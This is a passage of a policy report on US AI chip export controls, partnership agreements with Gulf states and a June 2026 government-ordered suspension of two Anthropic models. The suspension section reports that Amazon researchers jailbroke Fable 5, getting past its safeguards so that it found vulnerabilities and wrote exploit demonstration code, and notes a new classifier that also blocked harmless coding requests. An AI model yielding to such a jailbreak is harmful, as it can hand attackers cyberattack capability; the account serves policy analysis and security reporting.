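The 12 million threshold applies to computing power provided to companies from the listed countries. The operator provides them with 14.2 million, so it must have a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue the service unchanged.

The operator could instead take back 142 of the customer's 900 chips. At 15,824 TPP each, the remaining 758 would total just under 12 million TPP, which should bring the service below the threshold. Moving 400 of the 900 chips to another site would not help if the two sites were linked. Each site would be below the threshold, with about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, but their total would still be 14.2 million.

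Whether the operator needs a licence also depends on the model of chip. A slower plug-in card version of the H100 is rated at about 756 trillion operations per second, or about 12,100 TPP. Nine hundred of these cards would provide only 10.9 million TPP, so the operator would not need a licence for the service.

A second Chinese-owned customer would complicate the calculation. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". The firm considers how to combine customers' computing power a key issue for public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. Until BIS clarifies this, adding the customers' shares together is the cautious approach.

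The operator should first confirm who ultimately owns its customer and what the customer does with the chips, since a recommender system would be exempt. It should then apply well before February and plan for a refusal. If BIS refuses, the operator can either honour its contract and risk losing future chip supplies, or reduce the service and face a claim from its customer.

Timing would make a large difference. If the customer had rented 700 chips before November 19 and asked for 100 more afterwards, its share would rise from 11.1 million to 12.7 million TPP. The operator would need a licence before providing the extra chips, with no 90-day allowance. The operator would still need a licence to buy another 500 chips for purely Malaysian customers, because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

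### Validated end-users and affiliates

BIS has long offered foreign companies a more durable permission than an ordinary licence. A company that passes a review becomes a "validated end-user", and American suppliers can then send it approved items without applying for a licence each time. In October 2024 BIS extended this status to data centres (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure.

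The experience of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with large memory-chip factories in China, suggests how long validated end-user status lasts. The October 2022 controls threatened their supply of American chipmaking tools, so the US government gave them permission to keep receiving the tools for a year. In October 2023 it replaced that permission with validated end-user status, which had no end date. South Korean officials welcomed the change as a lasting solution.

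On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the status from subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix and from a former Intel unit in Dalian whose factory SK Hynix had bought. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* calls the three Chinese, but their owners were foreign. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, also lost the status for its factory in Nanjing.

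The withdrawal took effect on December 31, 2025, 120 days after BIS published it. BIS said it intended to grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. By the start of 2026, the companies had annual licences for their tools.

This withdrawal was mild by the standards of export control, since the companies had four months' notice and production continued. But the original permission, which had no end date, lasted only a little over two years, and its replacement needed renewal every year. Each renewal gives the US government another chance to ask for something in return. An approved data centre would be in much the same position.

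The "Affiliates Rule" of September 2025 gave companies far less time. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. The rule automatically extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It took effect on September 29, the day before its publication, according to Thompson Coburn's *Department of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). A data centre's long-standing customer could therefore have become restricted overnight because of its owners.

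Six weeks later BIS suspended the restriction for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also contained the amendments that would restore it on November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension. Suppliers knew the planned end date from the start, which made the suspension easier to plan around than one that applied "until further notice".

### Notice and treatment of existing users

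| Change | Direction | Notice before it took effect | Treatment of existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Tighter | Two weeks or less | Installed chips could keep running, but supplies for Chinese supercomputers needed a licence |
| Macau, January 2023 | Tighter | None | Installed chips could keep running |
| October 2023 controls | Tighter | About a month | Installed chips could keep running, but Chinese-owned firms abroad needed licences for more |
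| Data centres as validated end-users, October 2024 | Looser | None needed | Approved data centres could receive chips without separate licences |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Mostly tighter | 120 days, or a year for a few provisions | Shipments en route on May 15 had until June 16 |
| Decision not to enforce it, May 2025 | Looser | None needed | Buyers avoided the new limits, but the rule stayed in the regulations |
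| Withdrawal of validated end-user status, August 2025 | Tighter | 120 days from publication | Factories in China continued under annual licences |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Tighter, then suspended for a year | None | Companies owned by listed firms became restricted at once |
| Case-by-case policy, January 2026 | Looser | None needed | Licensed Chinese buyers had to wait behind American ones |
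| Guidance of May 31, 2026 | Tighter in practice | None | Use and servicing could continue "until further notice" |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tighter | Three days | 90 days to license existing services and 30 days for shipments en route |

The two changes with 120 days' notice came from administrations of different parties, so party alone doesn't explain long notice. Both changes restricted companies that BIS regarded as broadly legitimate. BIS gave the shortest notice when it was trying to close a route to China, presumably because a long warning would have let buyers stock up.

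Existing users had only narrow protection throughout this period. Savings clauses covered goods in transit but not unfilled orders or plans to expand. Owning chips protected a data centre's present capacity better than any formal assurance, because BIS did not generally order foreign owners to stop using lawfully acquired chips. The November 2026 rule considerably weakens the protection from ownership for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

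### What the public record leaves out

The published rules do not show how often foreign buyers get chips. US law keeps most information about individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders usually learn of a decision only if the company or a government announces it, as some have done with licences for Gulf buyers. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how long decisions take, or whether "case-by-case review" means that BIS approves nine applications in ten or one in ten.

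BIS once planned to publish part of this information under the Diffusion Rule. It set up an online table showing each country's allocation and the TPP BIS had licensed so far, and promised to update it regularly. The table is dated January 15, 2025, the day BIS published the rule.

Is-informed letters are also missing from the official record. On October 23, 2023, the US government told Nvidia that the new licence requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately, more than three weeks before the rule's published effective date. Buyers expecting deliveries in early November lost the notice period the rule had given them.

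In April 2025 another letter required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the existing limits. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Both letters became public because Nvidia, as a listed company, had to tell its investors. A private data-centre operator that received such a letter would not have to disclose it, so its customers might learn of it only when the operator failed to deliver.

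## What governments promise in AI partnership agreements

None of the published texts of the American AI partnerships guarantees a foreign buyer continued access to compute. In the most specific one, a November 2026 deal with Qatar, the US government agreed to authorise chip exports up to a stated maximum. In the others, it agreed only to help, to handle licence applications sooner, or to try to provide access. It could therefore refuse or revoke most licences without breaking a written promise, so the agreements do little to solve the commitment problem.

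### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced their AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States "will facilitate" closer cooperation, including a 1-gigawatt data centre that would be part of a 5-gigawatt campus.

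The framework gives the plan's size in gigawatts rather than chips. The best-known chip figure, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, came from two unnamed sources who described a preliminary agreement that might last until 2030, according to Malay Mail (2025). They said 100,000 chips a year would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company. The UAE made more concrete commitments, including investing in American data centres and bringing its security regulations closer to US rules, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

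American companies got the first licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had in September approved chip shipments to its UAE data centres. The shipments were equal in computing power to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips but contained far fewer chips, because Microsoft was sending GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the initial permits left out G42 and that each country expected the other to match its investment dollar for dollar, so access depended on Emirati investment as well as on security.

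In November 2025, six months after the framework, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The president of the US-UAE Business Council welcomed the decision in *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* as allowing "immediate export". But 35,000 chips is about a third of what the unnamed sources had said G42 would get each year. The chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the first gigawatt, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and the rest of the server.

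The gap was similar in Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to sell the Saudi company Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. That November the US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House described the memorandum, a type of document that is usually non-binding, as giving the kingdom access to leading American systems.

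It is harder to find out how many chips have arrived, because most licence information is confidential. The clearest figure comes from Microsoft, which said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the campus's first 500 megawatts will come online in 2026, but a data centre can have power before it has all its chips.

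The UAE Embassy also reports that in July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners in the export regulations. This may matter more than any announced quantity. Under the October 2023 chip rules, suppliers generally did not need a licence to send advanced chips to A:5 countries, unless the buyer was Chinese-owned. If the UAE has the same treatment, most of its buyers now depend on the country's place on the list rather than on individual licences. BIS can change a country's place, and has threatened to do so for countries that tolerate evasion.

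The Qatar deal comes closest to a promise of licences. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce says it "has agreed to authorize" the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's current term for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will continuously monitor compliance.

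A refusal in 2027 would break that undertaking if Qatar had met the conditions. But 300,000 is a ceiling, so the department could approve far fewer chips within the announced terms. The department announced no minimum, no deadline for decisions and no compensation.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the programme, consortia of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department approves, or "designates", packages it considers to be in the national interest, and American diplomats then promote them abroad.

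The benefits go to the seller. In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the department offers designated packages "one or more" of four kinds of support, when American officials consider it in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at programme events
- priority review of related export licence applications
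- priority referral to federal lenders

The same notice states that there is no guarantee that BIS will approve a licence or that an agency will provide finance. Under a separate clause, headed "No obligation", the government need not designate any proposal or provide any specific support. The department also reserved the right to change, suspend or end the call for proposals.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's other programme documents do not promise continued access either. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) repeats the offer of priority for licence reviews and federal credit. The programme page, *AI Consortia*, offers "prioritized processing" of applications at BIS. Faster processing could help a buyer who is waiting for chips, but it does not help one whose supplier has just lost its licence.

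Federal finance is also limited. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the two main lenders have about $305 billion in authorised funding for the next six years, which must also cover mines, power stations and all other projects. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. One of the lenders also sells political risk insurance, which protects investors against expropriation, currency problems and conflict in the host country. It does not protect a customer, such as a hospital in Nairobi, against Washington cutting off its AI service.

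The programme has moved more slowly than planned. IFP notes that the executive order required a call for proposals by October 2025, but the department opened it on April 1, 2026. The department had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had aimed to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the target for applications filed on the last day was a decision by late September.

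The department named the first 33 consortia on November 16. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups, and *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) notes that selection is not an export contract. Applications for a second type of consortium, which companies form around a single foreign deal, opened on November 30.

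### Pax Silica

The US-led Pax Silica initiative covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* addresses access in one sentence, in which the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, specify how much access they will provide or set up a way to settle disputes. Britain and Japan were among the first to sign, but signing did not exempt them six months later, when the US government required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

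The governments have revised other parts of the text, but the sentence on access is the same in the original and a later version. The original, which NE Global printed in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, called for reducing "coercive dependencies". The later version, on a Lithuanian government website, changes this to "excessive dependencies" and drops the aim of building only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern".

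Washington may also bar members of Pax Silica from joining competing initiatives, according to a draft State Department letter to countries that Reuters described in August 2026. The report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, named Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation. The draft was undated, and officials might still have changed it. If they sent it as written, a government could lose its partner status over a diplomatic choice unrelated to how it used its chips.

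### The 1975 grain agreement

The United States once made a much stronger promise to its main adversary, the Soviet Union. Large Soviet grain purchases had pushed up American food prices in the early 1970s, and Washington had interrupted sales more than once. In October 1975 the two governments signed a five-year agreement covering purchases from October 1976. It required the Soviet Union to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American wheat and maize a year and allowed it to buy 2 million more without asking permission.

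In Article II, the US government promised not to use its discretionary powers to restrict exports of that grain. It could reduce the amount only if the American grain supply fell below 225 million tonnes. Private companies sold the grain at market prices, and the government promised only not to block those sales. It could make the same promise about chips without directing Nvidia's business.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan tested the guarantee. The Soviet Union already had permission to buy 25 million tonnes of grain in the year to September 1980. On January 4, 1980, President Carter blocked 17 million tonnes of that but let exporters ship the 8 million that were guaranteed. The guarantee held during one of the worst crises of the later Cold War, though it covered only about a third of what the Soviet Union had expected to buy.

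The agreement provided for regular consultations but not for a court, a bond or damages. Its precision probably helped it hold, because any official could see which shipments were protected. American farmers also wanted the sales, and the Soviet duty to buy gave them a steady customer. Carter took relatively little security risk by letting the grain through, but a president who believed that a shipment of chips would help an enemy design weapons might not keep a similar promise.

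| Text | Legally binding? | What the US government undertook | Could a later licence decision override it? | Remedy for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, 2025 | No sign that it is | To facilitate cooperation | Yes | None announced |
| Saudi memorandum, 2025 | Normally not | To give access, in general terms | Yes | None announced |
| Qatar deal, 2026 | Unclear from the announcement | To authorise up to 300,000 chips | Yes, though a refusal might break the undertaking | None announced |
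| Exports Program | No promise to the buyer | To give sellers priority, when officials see a US interest | Yes | None |
| Pax Silica | No | To "endeavor" to provide access | Yes | None |
| Grain agreement, 1975 | Yes | Not to restrict up to 8 million tonnes a year | Only in breach of the agreement, unless US grain was short | Consultations |

### Contract sanctity

Congress responded to the grain embargo by protecting existing contracts, a principle known as contract sanctity. The Futures Trading Act of 1982 bars the president from blocking farm exports under a contract signed before he announced the restriction, if the contract requires delivery within 270 days after the restriction begins. The protection does not apply when Congress has declared war or the president has declared a national emergency. The emergency exception is broad because the United States nearly always has dozens of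 declared emergencies in force.

Industrial exporters had a similar grievance. In 1981 and 1982 President Reagan stopped American companies, and later their foreign subsidiaries and licensees, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe, even under contracts they had already signed. Congress amended the main export control statute in 1985. From then on, a president imposing controls for foreign policy reasons could not interrupt earlier contracts or existing licences without certifying to Congress that:

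- a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests
- stopping the exports would help to remedy it
- the controls would last only as long as the threat

The rule did not cover controls imposed for national security, so an administration could often avoid it by citing national security as the reason. The rule also had much less effect after the statute lapsed in 2001, because presidents continued the controls under emergency powers that did not protect contracts.

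The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the old statute, contains no equivalent protection. It states a general aim that export controls should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but a foreign buyer cannot enforce this. American law therefore protects overseas buyers of wheat more than overseas buyers of AI chips. BIS decides whether a new chip rule includes a savings clause.

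### Shared interests or one-sided dependence

Supporters of the new agreements argue that they give both sides a reason to keep trading. Bean points out in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the United States cannot supply all the minerals, factories, ports and electricity that AI needs, so each partner has something to offer. IFP believes the Exports Program can bring American technology to countries that companies might otherwise neglect. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission expected cooperation to contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

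The agreements have probably sped up supply in the Gulf, where exporters needed licences and G42 got its authorisation within six months. The Exports Program might do the same elsewhere. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* identifies faster licensing as one of the program's most valuable benefits, but only for countries where exporters need a licence. In Malaysia and Brazil, faster licensing would shorten a delay that Washington itself introduced in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for buyers without an American parent company.

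Critics say the agreements create one-sided dependence, and IFP, a supporter of the agreements, provides some evidence for that view. It recommends American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies because the provider can revoke access if necessary. It also argues that subscriptions tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". IFP recognises that this is a difficulty because most countries want American technology without depending on the United States. Two-thirds of the chips in the Qatar deal are for American-operated data centres, where the host would have the least control after a cut-off.

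The investment terms also favour Washington. Emirati money in American data centres is under US jurisdiction, so the US government could freeze it in a dispute. The buyer has therefore given what Williamson calls a hostage, and the published terms do not require Washington to give one in return.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, raise a different objection, that the government may approve deals companies would have made anyway. If so, a buyer can infer very little from a designation about Washington's willingness to protect its supply. Bean, who defends Pax Silica, concedes that it has produced few tangible results. He wants specific projects, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by its first anniversary in December 2026. Unlike a signature on the declaration, those would give American companies and legislators something to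 lose if the partnership failed.

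## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so by that night it had disabled both models for everyone. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on July 1. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

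### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed.

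*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. An unnamed Anthropic source gave Axios the same figure, but for a phone call that came before the letter. The source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, and took effect immediately. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's statements give the time of the letter but do not mention the 90 minutes, so the figure rests on one anonymous account of the call. Customers had at most a few hours' notice, from the letter to the shutdown.

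Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties, and it was enough to end access worldwide in an evening. It applied "until further notice" to any destination worldwide and to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. In export law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

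Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. The exemption covered these institutions' foreign employees but not foreign companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

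On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there, which it promised to do "as quickly as possible". Foreign partners did not immediately get access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to these partners.

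The restored Fable 5 also behaved slightly differently because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which then went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### The security case

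The letter gave no specific reason. The government's case has come mainly from officials' remarks and from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon operable, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. In this account, the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

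Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports part of this argument. The company says the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would have given the public that ability. Amazon's researchers got past some of the safeguards within days of the release, and Anthropic accepts that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why only Anthropic received an order.

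Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed no unusual capability. Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the researchers had made requests that ordinary defenders would make. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that, according to Spencer Fane, called the threat overstated.

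The two sides disagreed about how much a minor jailbreak reveals about the risk of a major one. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It said Amazon's technique had got only requests in this margin past the classifiers. Officials could reasonably have answered that someone who did this so quickly might soon get dangerous requests through too. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but the tests could not rule out a worse technique.

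The government's own testing weakens the case for an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Export law was also poorly suited to this danger. The jailbreak would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so the order's terms mainly extended the block to allies and foreign nationals living in the United States. The letter did not literally require a complete shutdown, but the shutdown gave the company and the government time to fix the flaw for all users.

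### Whether remote use is an export

BIS had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop chip and equipment sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

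- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia.

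Neither provision fits the order neatly. Section 744.22 concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway. Section 4817 has its own procedure, which four members of the House of Representatives said requires consultation between agencies and public notice. They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked for the evidence of military-intelligence use and the criteria for restoring access.

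The larger difficulty is that both provisions concern exports, and a person abroad who uses a hosted model may not be receiving an export. Rozenshtein considered whether the government might be controlling the model's weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Export law is best suited to controlling weights, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them. It could also indirectly affect foreign customers served from a data centre abroad, because the supplier must first send a copy of the weights there.

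The government has a more promising argument based on the models' outputs. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might count as controlled technology, and sending it abroad might count as an export. Partly for this reason, Rozenshtein thought the legal framework "facially plausible". But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models and did not identify any outputs or the controlled items they would help to develop.

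To justify stopping all foreign use, the department would probably have to treat access itself as an export. BIS took the opposite view in the 2009 and 2014 opinions that had left chip rentals uncontrolled, and in another from 2011. It said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In 2016 BIS also explained that potential access to technology does not by itself "release" it, because the technology remains hidden. This matters for foreigners inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology legally counts as an export to their home country only if the technology is released.

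The department could argue that AI models are different because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, whose source code programmers can sometimes reconstruct from the version a computer runs. The regulations still do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The distillation argument is also much stronger against a laboratory sending millions of questions than against a company using a model to summarise its contracts.

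Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further, writing in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. The sentence imposing the licence requirement refers to exports and transfers "of the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention remote use. If he was right, Anthropic shut down a service that the order did not cover. But the company faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, and officials had already told it by phone what they wanted. An order's weak legal basis therefore does little to protect customers when their supplier has such strong reasons to obey.

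Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer power to regulate remote use of items under its control. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. If the bill became law, foreign customers would lose their main legal argument against another such order. BIS's November 2026 chip rule instead used control over chip supplies to influence whom data centres serve.

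### What customers could do

Most customers could switch models because the order did not affect Anthropic's others, including Claude Sonnet 4, the model listed in the British government's record of GOV.UK Chat. A company using Fable 5 for routine programming could move to the older Opus 4.8 after testing its software with it.

Switching was harder for anyone who needed the most capable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, but at the government's request it initially limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A customer with contracts at both companies could still have had access to neither of the newest models. A second American supplier protects a foreign buyer better against one company's failure than against a US government decision.

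Customers who preferred to wait did not know when access would resume. They could not apply for the licence themselves, because the letter set out a procedure for Anthropic to follow, and they had no formal part in the negotiations. Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted the controls through direct communications with Anthropic, without consulting the businesses that used the models.

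On June 23, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, DC. The company, based in San Jose, California, sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, so even a shutdown limited to foreigners would have affected it. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. Legion also argued that the models or their outputs were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions.

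Legion called the harm "existential" because it could never recover the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. But the government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and the company dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported the dismissal on July 31. The court therefore never decided whether remote use is an export. A short suspension can end before a court rules on it, which leaves the government free to use the same legal theory again.

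Legion sued the government, not Anthropic. A claim against Anthropic would have depended on whether its contract with Legion allowed suspensions required by law, as standard cloud terms commonly do. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, noted that typical service contracts often give customers credits for short technical outages and may let them leave after a long failure, but an 18-day suspension by government order falls between the two. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither its June 12 statement nor its announcement of the models' return offered refunds or credits.

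The firm recommends that future contracts address this. They could require a supplier to warn customers of a threatened order, reduce its fees during a suspension, help customers move to another model and let them leave after a set period. Customers could also ask who pays if the government makes the supplier change the model, as happened with Fable's stricter classifier. These terms would spread the cost of a suspension more fairly, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running on June 13.

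### Allied governments and later releases

The order cut off some of the US government's closest partners in AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the release. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. The June 26 exemption did not help allied governments. Semafor reported that day that European officials and other allies had expressed frustration at depending on decisions in Washington. Semafor did not name or quote the officials, so it is hard to judge how far the complaint went beyond private irritation.

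Washington's concerns about who received the models extended to companies in allied countries. Semafor also reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Foreign customers cannot influence whether a model meets that test.

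The June 30 letter also left another suspension possible. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The letter did not define what would count as a breach, and it did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

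The likelihood of another suspension is very uncertain, and one case is not enough to estimate the annual risk that a buyer needs to compare remote access with a local service. Some of the causes were particular to Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Better relations with the government, or a faster response to the next jailbreak report, might prevent another suspension. But rival companies' models will probably reach the level of capability that alarmed officials, and the government now knows that it can stop access by sending a letter.

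Earlier review could make sudden withdrawals rarer, because officials would raise objections before customers came to rely on a model. An executive order of June 2 had already created a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. After the suspension, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Neither the order nor Anthropic's promises guarantee that foreign customers will receive a model at the same time as American ones. Users abroad may therefore face less risk of losing a model but more risk of waiting longer for a new one.

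The government had still not published its review framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the chance to test new American models before release, even if British customers could use them afterwards.

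## Cloud services cut off by sanctions or by the supplier's own rules

Sanctions and suppliers' own rules usually target particular customers, unlike the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which affected every foreign customer at once. The supplier also often has some choice about how much service to cut off. In most of the well-documented cases since 2022, existing customers got at most a few weeks' notice, and no supplier publicly offered to pay their moving costs.

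### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

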